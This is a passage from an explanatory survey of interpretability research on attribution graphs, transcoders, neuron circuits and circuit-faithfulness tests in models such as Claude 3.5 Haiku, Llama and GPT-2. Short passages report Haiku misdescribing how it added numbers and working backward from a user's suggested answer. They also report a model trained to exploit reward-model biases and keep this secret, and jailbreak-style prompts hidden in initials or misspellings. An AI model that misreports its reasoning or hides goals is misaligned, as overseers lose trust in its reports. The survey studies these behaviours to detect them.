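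- **Inhibiting "say a capital"** made the model give answers that weren't capitals.
- **Replacing "Texas" with "California"**, using latents from the Oakland prompt, made the model answer "Sacramento".

The swap is the most informative result. If the "Texas" latents only made every Texan city more likely, the "California" latents should have favoured Los Angeles as much as Sacramento. Some other swaps worked only when the researchers injected the new latents more strongly, mainly when the new place wasn't a US state. (Other researchers have since traced the same prompt through a model's own neurons, without a transcoder.)

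The weakening of the "Texas" latents is weaker evidence for the graph than it seems. Direct effects within the range of the intervention have to agree with the graph, because the experiment and the graph use the same decoder and encoder weights. The real tests of the graph are effects that pass through several steps, and above all changes in the model's answer.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

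Like Opus 4.6, Haiku ended the couplet about grabbing a carrot with "rabbit". The graph for "rabbit" led back to the line break, where latents for the rhyming sound fed latents for "rabbit" and "habit" before the model had written any of the second line. Lindsey and colleagues had expected the model to improvise and look for a rhyme only at the last word.

When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, the model ended the line with "habit" instead. They also suppressed both words and added a "green" latent from another poem, which forced a different ending only when done at the line break. Across 25 poems, adding a latent for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break made the line end in that word 70% of the time. The earlier words in the line changed too, as in "And all the world is wet and green".

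If an intervention on one token changes both a word several tokens later and the phrase leading up to it, that is good evidence that the model can plan an ending, but it doesn't show how often the model does so. Latents for planned words appeared in only about half of the poems studied, either because the model doesn't always plan or because the CLT lacks latents for some words. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* describes later work in which Hanna and Ameisen used two conditions to test for planning. The latents must predict the word before the model writes it, and they must affect whether the model writes it.

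### Adding 36 and 59

When Haiku adds 36 and 59, one path in the graph estimates the sum at around 92. Another computes the sum's last digit, 5, from the last digits 6 and 9, and the two results combine to give 95.

Interventions largely confirmed that the two paths are separate. Suppressing the latents for the final 6 changed the answer to 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. Suppressing those for the final 9 gave 91 rather than the 92 expected from 6 + 6, so the last digit doesn't always follow this pattern. The latent for "6 plus 9" was also active in lists of academic references, where the model had to add a journal's volume number to its founding year. Replacing it there with a latent for "9 plus 9" changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998.

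But when asked how it got 95, Haiku wrote that it added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The graph for the answer in that conversation contained the same kinds of latents as before and showed no sign of this procedure. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add by a separate process.

Such a mismatch matters more when the written steps are supposed to justify the answer. In another problem, Haiku had to multiply the cosine of 23423 by 5, and the user claimed to have worked out an answer of 4. Haiku wrote that the cosine was 0.8. According to the graph, it got 0.8 by dividing the user's answer by 5. When the researchers changed the user's answer, Haiku's working changed to match it.

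The companion paper also studied a model that researchers had trained to exploit the biases of reward models and to keep this secret. Reward models score a model's answers during training. One latent for these biases was active in all 100 short test conversations, but in only one of the same 100 texts without the conversation format. Suppressing the group of bias latents cut the model's probability of adding an unrequested verse about its own poem from about 48% to 12%. The researchers knew about the hidden goal in advance, so the experiment doesn't show that they would have found it otherwise.

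These examples are the successful cases. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say that even for those prompts they explained only a small fraction of what the model does.

### Why a head attended where it did

Frozen attention causes many of the failures. In the cosine problem, the graph shows what the model did with the user's suggestion but not why it attended to it. A simpler case is the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Haiku completes with "Sally". As expected, the graph has a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to the answer, but it doesn't show how the model picked out that word, which is the more interesting question.

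Freezing attention can reverse the result of an intervention. In one case, Haiku had started to answer a dangerous request hidden in the initials of several words, then stopped at the start of its second sentence. Setting latents for "new sentence" to zero made the model refuse directly when attention was frozen, but continue to comply when attention could respond to the change.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, add the missing explanation by breaking down the attention score, the dot product of a query and a key. If the stream at each position is a sum of latent directions, multiplying out gives

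score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (vᵢᵀ W_QK uⱼ) + terms for biases and errors,

where aᵢ and vᵢ are the values and directions of latents at the query's position, and bⱼ and uⱼ are those at the key's position. W_QK combines the head's query and key matrices. If an "opposite" latent of value 2 meets an "adjective" latent of value 3 and the bracket is 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score. The method also records how much each head contributes to each edge, so researchers know which scores to examine.

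On the "Sally" prompt, some heads marked the first "Sally" as the name of an aunt. Heads at the second "Aunt" then attended to names of aunts and uncles. When Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" latents from the keys of the relevant heads, the model predicted generic names for an aunt instead of "Sally".

To answer whether a banana is yellow, Haiku used some attention heads that attended from the colour to "banana" when the two matched, and others that did so when they clashed. Changing "yellow" to "red" only in these heads' queries flipped the answer from "Yes" to "No". Some of the same heads distinguished correct from incorrect sums. The researchers found no clear evidence that Haiku used the more predictable method of retrieving the colour of bananas and comparing it with the one in the question.

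A path between two distant layers can pass through so many combinations of attention heads that it is hard to work out how much each one contributes. Kamath and colleagues therefore used SAEs on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge spans only one layer. But the SAEs don't replace the MLPs, so effects through the MLPs are no longer linear, and the measured effects may hold only very close to the prompt under study. A high attention score also doesn't fully explain why a head attends to a token, because the token's attention weight depends on the scores of all the other tokens too.

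*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* instead looks for small subspaces in which matching queries and keys produce high scores, and finds some in large language models that represent categories of meaning.

### What doesn't appear in the graph

Reconstruction errors cause the most trouble on unusual prompts, where the CLT has had the least relevant training. Ameisen and colleagues used misspelled words with scrambled capitals to ask Haiku for malware, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had caused the refusal. People who try to get around a model's safeguards often write prompts of this kind.

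Graphs also leave out inactive latents, even though a latent's inactivity can be important to the answer. Haiku has "can't answer" latents that are active by default and suppressed by a familiar name. A graph for a question about Michael Jordan shows the path to "basketball", but not these suppressed latents. The researchers found them by comparing the question with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin. This approach requires researchers to know what to compare, so they lose one of the method's main attractions, the ability to explore a graph without a hypothesis.

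### The right output from the wrong mechanism

A CLT could predict all the MLP outputs correctly and still compute the outputs differently from the original model. Collapsing repeated steps makes this more likely. On the Copenhagen prompt, the graph from separate transcoders contained latents for Copenhagen and Denmark that strengthened each other over several layers. The simpler CLT graph omits this interaction, so if it also happens in the original model, the CLT graph is wrong about the mechanism.

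Ameisen and colleagues checked the agreement more broadly on 20 prompts by ablating each latent in turn and measuring how the later ones changed. The size of the change had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence shown in the graph, where 1 would mean the same order. They also made matching changes in the local replacement model and the original. One layer later, the changes in activation had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers, so short stretches of a graph are more reliable than long chains. Larger dictionaries did slightly worse on this test even though they reconstructed the MLP outputs better.

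A graph may also fail to predict an intervention's effect because latents have thresholds. An edge describes a change in a latent's input, and a small change can turn the latent on or off. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) measured how often this happens in five public pairs of TopK SAEs on adjacent layers of small Pythia models. Zeroing one latent changed which latents the next layer's SAE selected in 74% to 89% of cases.

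Suppose an SAE keeps the two largest of the scores 5, 3 and 2.9, and an intervention lowers the 3 to 2.8. The true latent values go from (5, 3, 0) to (5, 0, 2.9). A standard attribution graph keeps the original two latents selected and predicts (5, 2.8, 0). Its relative error, the length of the error divided by the length of the true change, is 0.97, so the prediction is barely better than predicting no change.

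Li's margin graph adds the predicted changes to all the scores, including those of inactive latents, and then selects the top scores again. In the example, the result is exact. On one pair of SAEs for Pythia-70M, this method lowered the median relative error from 0.739 to 0.121.

Yet the margin graph was worse at predicting what the language model would do. Li inserted each graph's predicted latent values into the model and compared the resulting change in the model's preference for the correct verb form with the change that the actual intervention caused. The average error was 0.285 logits for the margin graph and 0.146 for the standard graph, while predicting no change gave 0.237. The margin graph did worse because swapping one latent for another can move the SAE's reconstruction much further than the activation itself moves. Normally a change in the reconstruction error cancels the excess,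 but the test held that error fixed.

So the better choice depends on the question. Someone who wants to know which latents an intervention would turn on or off should select again or rerun the model. Rerunning was faster on a GPU at every number of interventions Li timed. The output result comes from one task and one pair of SAEs. Li also didn't test transcoders, and the standard graph's error was only 0.075 for a pair of ReLU SAEs, whose latents fade in gradually from zero. The JumpReLU latents in a CLT jump at their thresholds, as in the "say Austin" example, but these numbers aren't enough to estimate how large the problem is for CLTs.

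The cut-off also affects comparisons between SAEs trained from different random seeds. Li rewrote one SAE pair's graph in terms of another pair's latents. Using all of the second pair's latents recovered 85% of the original graph by squared size, but using just the selected ones recovered only 47%. Most of the loss involved latents just below the cut-off.

### Open tools and replications

Anthropic's CLTs are private, so outside researchers needed their own tools and dictionaries. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced circuit-tracer, a library by Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski that builds attribution graphs for open models and lets users test them by changing latent values. The first examples used Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring latents, also lets people make graphs without writing code, and has since added graphs that include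 latents for attention. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extended the method to a Gemma 3 model that takes images as input.

Training a CLT still takes a lot of compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that one with 5 million latents for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 would take about 3,800 hours on a single H100, a high-end AI chip. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) released *CLT-Forge*, a library that spreads the work over several chips and compresses the stored activations. They trained a CLT with about a million latents for Llama-3.2-1B in 17 hours on eight H100s. Compression reduced storage from about 20 terabytes to 4.

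Draye and colleagues report replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) lets layers share a budget of active latents. It reports a replacement score of 0.62 and completeness of 0.90 on 100 prompts, compared with 0.58 and 0.89 when each layer has a fixed number of active latents. Scores from different projects are hard to compare because the models and prompts differ. Draye and colleagues also found that optimizing directly for a higher replacement score made training unstable.

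A more demanding check is to trace a mechanism that researchers already understand from other methods. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, tested this on GPT-2 small with the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which the model should continue with a number above 11. Earlier work had found MLP neurons that promote years after the one in the prompt and suppress earlier ones. Goodfire trained a CLT with about 590,000 latents, and the resulting replacement model reached 59% token accuracy, in line with the original result.

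The graph contained latents that were active just before larger numbers in a sequence, including one that responded to a date in Roman numerals. But they affected the output differently from the known neurons. The most influential latent for the answer "18" promoted large numbers almost regardless of the starting year, so it would promote 62 even after 90. Another contributed only when the starting year was between 6 and 14. Goodfire selected all these latents from a single prompt about the year 11, and suspected that many similar ones cover other ranges. A graph for one prompt can therefore include relevant parts of a mechanism but still be misleading about the general rule.

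## Tracing circuits in neurons and weights

Goodfire's test on GPT-2 small showed that transcoder latents can affect the output differently from the neurons they replace. Tracing the neurons themselves avoids this problem. It needs no trained dictionary, so there is no reconstruction error, and researchers can apply it to every version of a model saved during training. Most researchers had given up on neurons because so many seemed to respond to unrelated inputs, but in 2026 several groups argued that this had been premature.

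### What a gated neuron reads and writes

The neurons described so far take one dot product with the residual stream. Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and many other recent models use gated neurons, which take two. If x is the stream as the MLP reads it, a gated neuron computes

a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

and adds a·w to the stream. The vectors g, u and w are fixed after training. SiLU(z) is z multiplied by a number between 0 and 1, which is close to 1 when z is large and positive and close to 0 when z is large and negative. The first factor therefore acts as a gate.

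Suppose g · x is 3, which makes SiLU about 2.86. If u · x is 2, the neuron adds 5.7w to the stream, and if u · x is −2, it adds −5.7w. If g · x is −3, SiLU is only about −0.14, so with the same values of u · x the neuron adds or subtracts just 0.28w. The text changes the size and sign of what the neuron adds, but w is fixed. Researchers call the two signs the neuron's poles, and often describe them separately because they can have different functions.

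The nonlinear step acts on each gated neuron separately, as it does with simpler neurons, so the neuron values are a reasonable place to look for meaningful units. Coordinates made distinct by the architecture in this way are called a privileged basis.

The next step loses this advantage. A matrix called the down projection, whose columns are the vectors w, adds up the neurons' contributions to produce the MLP's output. In Llama 3.1 8B, that output has 4,096 coordinates, and one active neuron normally changes nearly all of them. A circuit made of output coordinates may therefore need thousands of nodes to preserve the effect of a single neuron. Earlier comparisons between neurons and SAE latents often used these coordinates, which made neurons look much worse than they are.

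### Two hundred neurons for a verb

Arora and colleagues measured the difference on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. When they searched with integrated gradients, circuits made of neuron values were about 100 times smaller than equally faithful circuits made of output coordinates, but still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE latents. Switching to RelP, the gradient method that freezes nonlinear operations, removed the remaining difference in size. About 200 neurons, out of nearly 460,000 at each token, were then enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness.

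Only neurons count as nodes in these circuits. The attention heads keep running, so the 200 neurons are only the MLPs' part of the mechanism. The SAEs in this comparison came from *Llama Scope*, and results for two Gemma 2 models with Gemma Scope SAEs supported the same conclusions. These results remove a common reason for training a dictionary, the expectation that neuron circuits would be unmanageably large.

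Arora and colleagues also ran the search without a second prompt, comparing each neuron's activation with zero instead of its value on a matching sentence, and neurons again gave small, faithful circuits. This matters because most interesting behaviour can't be captured by pairs of sentences that differ by one word.

Connections are harder to reduce than neurons. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 edges to get above 80% faithfulness, which is too many for anyone to read in a diagram, even one with few nodes. They estimated the direct effect of one neuron on another by blocking gradients from passing through the MLPs in between, and this selected better edges than also counting indirect routes.

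### Dallas, Texas and Austin without a transcoder

Arora and colleagues then traced the Dallas question in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. They kept every neuron whose estimated contribution was at least 0.5% of the combined logits of the top five answers, except 12 they excluded by hand, which left 257. A language model had written descriptions of the neurons in an earlier project. Arora and colleagues picked out 23 neurons with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

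These groups match the ones that Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku with a transcoder. Steering, which here meant multiplying a group's values by a constant, changed the top answer as expected for every group except "state". Suppressing "Texas", for example, made the model name the capitals of other states.

Rescaling one neuron, whose description refers to the word "is" in sentences about state capitals, had a surprisingly large effect. It could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state ("Texas" instead of "Austin") on most of 50 similar questions. This is good evidence that the model works out the state as a step toward finding the capital.

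The agreement between the two studies is less striking because the researchers already knew which groups to look for and chose 23 of 257 neurons. They also chose the steering strength separately for each group. Some of the neuron descriptions also fit their groups only loosely. One neuron in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and the description of one in the "say Austin" group mentions words ending in "un". The steering results don't depend on these labels, so they are the stronger evidence. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and they want better ways to group and describe them.

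### How many jobs a neuron has

A small circuit is only useful if people can say what its parts do. Nick Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published by Goodfire in October 2026, gives the most optimistic view of whether they can. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% had two related jobs, and Cammarata and colleagues did not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%.

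This is far from the older estimates. In the automated project on GPT-2, which Cammarata started at OpenAI, fewer than 2% of neurons had good explanations. Cammarata attributes the change to better tools and newer architectures.

The essay also reinterprets the neurons that first made researchers doubt this approach. A famous neuron in the image model InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape common to both. Almost no neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1 were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after ordinary architectural improvements, with the same model size and training data.

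Cammarata thinks most of the remaining confusion comes from neurons that start responding to related things during training. One neuron first detected "iy", came to detect "diy" and later responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might conclude that it combines unrelated things at random.

The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines, which could be called one broad job or several narrow ones. Cammarata acknowledges this and adds that the share also varies with the layer and with how much weak activity one examines. The figure is best read as a rough claim that most neurons are not arbitrary mixtures. A short label can still miss part of what a neuron does. Someone relying on the label "iy", for example, would not expect an offshoot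 such as "do it yourself".

### Removing weak activations and predicting strong ones

In November, Goodfire followed up with *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical study of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, each MLP layer contains many small MLPs called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. For each token, the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of the chosen experts' neuron values to zero. This raised the language-modelling loss by only 2.9%.

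If ten times as much compute lowers loss by 11%, as assumed earlier, a 2.9% rise in loss is equivalent to training with a little over half of the compute. That would be much less damage than Gao and colleagues measured when they inserted an SAE into GPT-4, although the assumption is only illustrative and the models are very different. Average loss can also rise only slightly when a few abilities are seriously impaired.

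Tigges and colleagues defined a neuron's functions by its connections. For each context, they traced which earlier components drove the neuron and how later ones used its output, then grouped similar contexts into "modes". Most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. Tracing connections is better than checking whether the texts that activate a neuron look alike, because the model may do the same computation on texts with little in common.

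AI agents then ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which the researchers tested in three ways:

- **Detection.** A model that had read the description could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.
- **Simulation.** A model predicted the neuron's values token by token where it was strongly active. Using the predictions in place of the ablated neuron recovered 73% of the damage that could be restored.
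- **Writing.** A model used the description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text.

Simulation is the most informative of these tests because it measures whether the description preserves what the rest of the model uses from the neuron. Detection is a much easier test. As with SAE latents, a description can have a high detection score even when most of the activations it predicts on ordinary text are false positives.

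All three tests favour strong activations. Tigges and colleagues report that neurons have most of their influence when their values are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. Strong activations are therefore a good place to start, but a complete explanation also has to cover the weak ones, which are far more numerous and whose effects can add up.

Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in favorable results from this research. The podcast Latent Space reported that the company had raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, OpenAI has discussed buying or partnering with Goodfire, and OpenAI's CEO was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Goodfire's commercial interest makes independent tests more valuable, though it doesn't mean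 the experiments are wrong.

### Reading a neuron from its output

Some of that outside evidence comes from Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers in a fellowship programme at Anthropic. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* examines what neurons write as well as what activates them. A neuron always writes the same vector w, so Shone and Dunlap could translate w into words with the Jacobian lens.

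One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the token "John" on both a prompt about password cracking, where it refers to the tool John the Ripper, and a prompt about the Gospels, where it refers to the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged only by its inputs, the neuron seems to have unrelated functions. The automatic description of when it activates doesn't mention "John".

In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. This makes it easier to follow a concept from layer to layer, and the difficulty of doing so had been another objection to using neurons.

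Whether promoting "John" counts as one job depends on what we want to predict. Knowing that the neuron promotes "John" helps predict the effect of ablating it. Predicting when it will be active requires a list of the Johns it responds to, who may have nothing in common except the name. So the low rate of unrelated outputs and the high rate of unrelated inputs in older studies can both be right.

Facts are still spread over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many of them before the model got a fact wrong. These neurons generally represented related concepts, so a person could interpret them. But an auditor who finds one neuron for a dangerous fact can't assume that removing that neuron removes the fact.

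In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), the same researchers tested neurons on safety tasks. They chose each neuron by its description, the passages that activated it most, and the words it promoted, without training on labelled examples. These neurons detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered the model about as well as trained methods did.

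An auditor also used neurons to help find behaviours that other researchers had deliberately trained into models. Judging by the neurons, most of the "unlearning" methods tested seem to hide the hazardous knowledge they are supposed to remove. Detection with neurons is therefore most attractive when nobody has labelled examples yet.

### What the critics dispute

Cammarata's essay attracted a lot of enthusiasm and some sharp criticism. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch that didn't make the underlying problems any easier. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on AI alignment theory, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models.

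Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% don't contradict each other, because one can know what each neuron does without understanding what the neurons do together. Cammarata also accepts that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question. If a concept exists only as a pattern across 50 neurons, accurate descriptions of all 50 may not reveal it.

The most detailed challenge so far concerns sparsity. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), a group writing as inneratom-ai measured how many neurons 23 open models needed for each token to keep the rise in loss to at most 2.9%. The share needed fell as models grew, from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest. But larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed still rose.

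| Model family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Goodfire's model looks sparser than these partly because of how Tigges and colleagues counted neurons. The model has a shared expert that processes every token, in addition to the experts chosen by the router, and they left the shared expert untouched. When inneratom-ai included it, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, instead of 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together instead of layer by layer lowered this to 12%.

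The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are, because it sends each expert only some of the tokens. In two other mixture-of-experts models, grouping the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm made the neurons look almost as selective. The group hasn't yet tested this on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

These results show how long a full explanation would be, but not that individual neurons are hard to describe. Arora and colleagues needed 200 neurons to preserve a choice between two verb forms, whereas preserving everything the largest Gemma 3 model predicts at one token takes about 286,000. Even if 97% of those had simple functions, more than 8,000 would remain.

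Attention is a bigger gap. A head's value vectors have no privileged basis, because nothing in the head acts on each coordinate separately, so there is no obvious equivalent of a neuron to label. RelP also freezes attention weights, so a neuron circuit for the Dallas question can't show why a head attended to "Dallas".

Another objection is that a description that works on the ordinary text researchers use may fail in new situations. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), the blogger testingthewaters welcomes Goodfire's results but points out that this research originally aimed to explain and predict unexpected behaviour in such situations. It is also unclear whether the findings apply to leading companies' models, whose architectures are secret.

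*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that, in the image classifier AlexNet, directions of greatest variance gave more complete and understandable explanations than neurons did. AlexNet dates from 2012 and has no gated neurons, so this is weak evidence about current language models, but it does show that neurons aren't the best units in every network.

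### Training a model with mostly zero weights

All of this work analyzes models that have already been trained. OpenAI researchers led by Leo Gao instead changed the training in *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (November 2025). In an ordinary transformer, each neuron reads from and writes to almost every coordinate of the residual stream. Gao's team forced most of the weights to be zero, so each neuron had only a few connections.

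After every training step, the researchers kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A neuron that could have read 4,000 coordinates would read about four. The sparsity also gives the residual stream a privileged basis, because rotating the stream would turn most of the zeros into nonzero weights. They can therefore try to interpret its individual coordinates, which would be pointless in an ordinary model.

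The team trained small models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of components that could still do the task with all other components fixed at their average values. These circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss.

One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit needs only two steps:

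1. In the first MLP, one neuron detects quotation marks of either kind, and another has a positive value for double marks and a negative one for single marks.
2. A later attention head uses the detector to find the opening mark and copies the value of the other neuron to the end of the string, where it determines the answer.

This explains why the head attends where it does, which the neuron circuits in Llama leave out. Another circuit tracked how deeply a list was nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over the text. The researchers predicted that a long list would dilute the average and cause mistakes, which it did. Correctly predicting a new failure is much stronger evidence for an explanation than reproducing the behaviour used to find it.

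Weight-sparse models need roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of similar ability, and the team had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Making a model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved the trade-off between ability and interpretability, but the method still needs too much compute to be practical for commercial chatbots.

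The researchers also trained sparse models alongside existing dense ones, with learned maps between their activations, so that a sparse circuit might explain a dense model. They called these results preliminary. Like a transcoder, such a sparse model is a replacement for the original, so it raises the same doubts about whether the two share a mechanism.

### Splitting trained weights into parts

Parameter decomposition works on the weights of an existing model without replacing them. The goal is to write the weights as a sum of simple parts, only a few of which matter on any one input.

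Suppose one matrix turns a "Dallas" direction d into a "Texas" direction t, and a "Lyon" direction l into a "France" direction f. We can write it as

W = t dᵀ + f lᵀ.

If the input is d, and d is perpendicular to l, we could delete the second part without changing the result. On an input about Lyon, we could delete the first part instead. The two parts may well use the same neurons, so this method can separate mechanisms that a neuron-by-neuron analysis would mix together. It also applies to attention matrices, which have no neurons to label.

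Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues introduced an early version in January 2025. Every part was as large as the whole network, so splitting a network with a million parameters into 1,000 parts meant storing a billion numbers. Bushnaq, Braun and Lee Sharkey used much smaller parts in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, published that June. Each part belongs to one matrix and consists of two vectors, like t and d in the example. For an MLP matrix in Llama 3.1 8B, one part would take about 18,000 numbers, compared with 59 million for the whole matrix.

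The training has three aims. First, the parts must add up to the original weights. Second, the total importance of the parts should be low on each input. A small extra network gives each part an importance between 0 and 1, and a penalty discourages a high total. Third, the model's output must stay nearly the same when the training procedure randomly weakens the less important parts. The procedure multiplies each part by a random number between its importance and 1, so a part with an importance of 0.8 keeps at least 80% of its size, and a part with an importance of 0 can be removed entirely.

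Randomly weakening the unimportant parts is a stricter test than deleting them all at once. If two parts have large effects that cancel each other, deleting both changes nothing, but weakening them by different amounts would reveal their effects.

Both papers tested the method on toy models whose mechanisms the researchers already knew. The later version recovered those mechanisms more reliably, depended less on careful tuning and handled somewhat larger models. Applying it to a full-size language model would take a lot of computation and human effort, though. Rebuilding one of Llama's MLP matrices exactly would normally take at least 4,096 parts, or about 75 million numbers, which is more than the matrix contains. Training would also require running the model repeatedly with different parts weakened, and researchers would still have to work out what each part does.

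## Whether a circuit explanation is correct and unique

Researchers who study toy models can check an explanation against a mechanism they already know. The mechanism inside a trained language model is not known in advance, so researchers usually test a circuit by ablating everything else and measuring how much of the behaviour remains. A circuit that passes this test can reproduce the behaviour, but it explains the behaviour only if its parts compute what the researchers think they compute and the full model reaches its answer in the same way.

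### One circuit, many scores

Wang and colleagues' circuit of 26 heads kept 87% of GPT-2 small's performance on the task with Mary and John. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) measured the same circuit in other reasonable ways, and some gave scores above 100% or below 0%.

Part of the difference comes from what each test treated as outside the circuit. Wang and colleagues specified which heads send information to which others, but they ablated only the heads outside the circuit. This left every connection between the circuit's own heads in place, including ones missing from their diagram. When Miller and colleagues ablated individual connections instead, the score rose substantially. With the token positions specified in the original circuit, the median was well over 100%, although this is the closest test of what Wang and colleagues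 had claimed.

The score also depends on the replacement values. Averages over many sentences gave higher scores than values from one other sentence, and the score kept rising as the average covered more sentences.

The score even depends on whether we average across prompts before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2 / 2.25 = 89%. Dividing prompt by prompt gives 75% and 200%, which average to 138%. On the real task, a few prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent. A circuit can therefore match the model on average but fail to match it on many individual prompts.

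Some of these ablation choices have a right answer. For example, researchers who describe a circuit as a set of connections should ablate connections. Other choices change what the circuit has to explain. Zero ablation removes the information that the next word should be a name, so the circuit has to include the parts that compute it. Mean ablation over similar sentences keeps that information, so the circuit can leave those parts out.

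### Statistical tests of published circuits

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) applied three strict tests to six circuits:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit should beat the full model on about half of the prompts and lose on the other half. The test allowed anything from 40% to 60%.
- **Independence:** after researchers ablate the circuit, the performance of what remains should be statistically unrelated to the full model's performance.
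- **Minimality:** removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an edge from a random path added to it.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two circuits built into a model by hand | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Naming the next variable in Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Mary and John | Fail | Fail | Fail |
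| Choosing a later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The last two circuits come from GPT-2 small, and the two above them come from toy transformers. Both GPT-2 circuits were still more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges, so they are far from arbitrary. But Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges from the Mary-and-John circuit, and about half from the later-year circuit, with little loss. A pass on the first two tests means only that the researchers found no significant deviation, and they didn't measure how often the tests would miss one.

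### When a second search finds a different circuit

Automatic methods make it easy to repeat a search with slightly different settings. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) measures the overlap between two circuits as the number of edges they share divided by the number of distinct edges across the two. When a gradient search on the later-year task in a Llama model used different replacement values and a different way of combining scores across prompts, the resulting circuit had an overlap of 0.086 with the typical circuit. For two circuits of 100 edges each, that means about 16 shared edges.

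Some of this variation is noise that better methods can reduce. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) describes a method, CEAP, that finds more consistent circuits across random samples of the same prompts. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), which varied only choices that other published work had made, found that circuits for one model and one task had an instability of 0.27, compared with 0.42 for random circuits of the same size.

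Different circuits can also reflect the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for one copying task, using common tokens in some runs and rare ones in others. Edges found for only one frequency group also helped with the others, even though the circuits had seemed to specialise by frequency. In all but the smallest model, the edges shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and the tests distinguished the two. They also found that keeping all of a component's outgoing edges, instead of only the selected ones, raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

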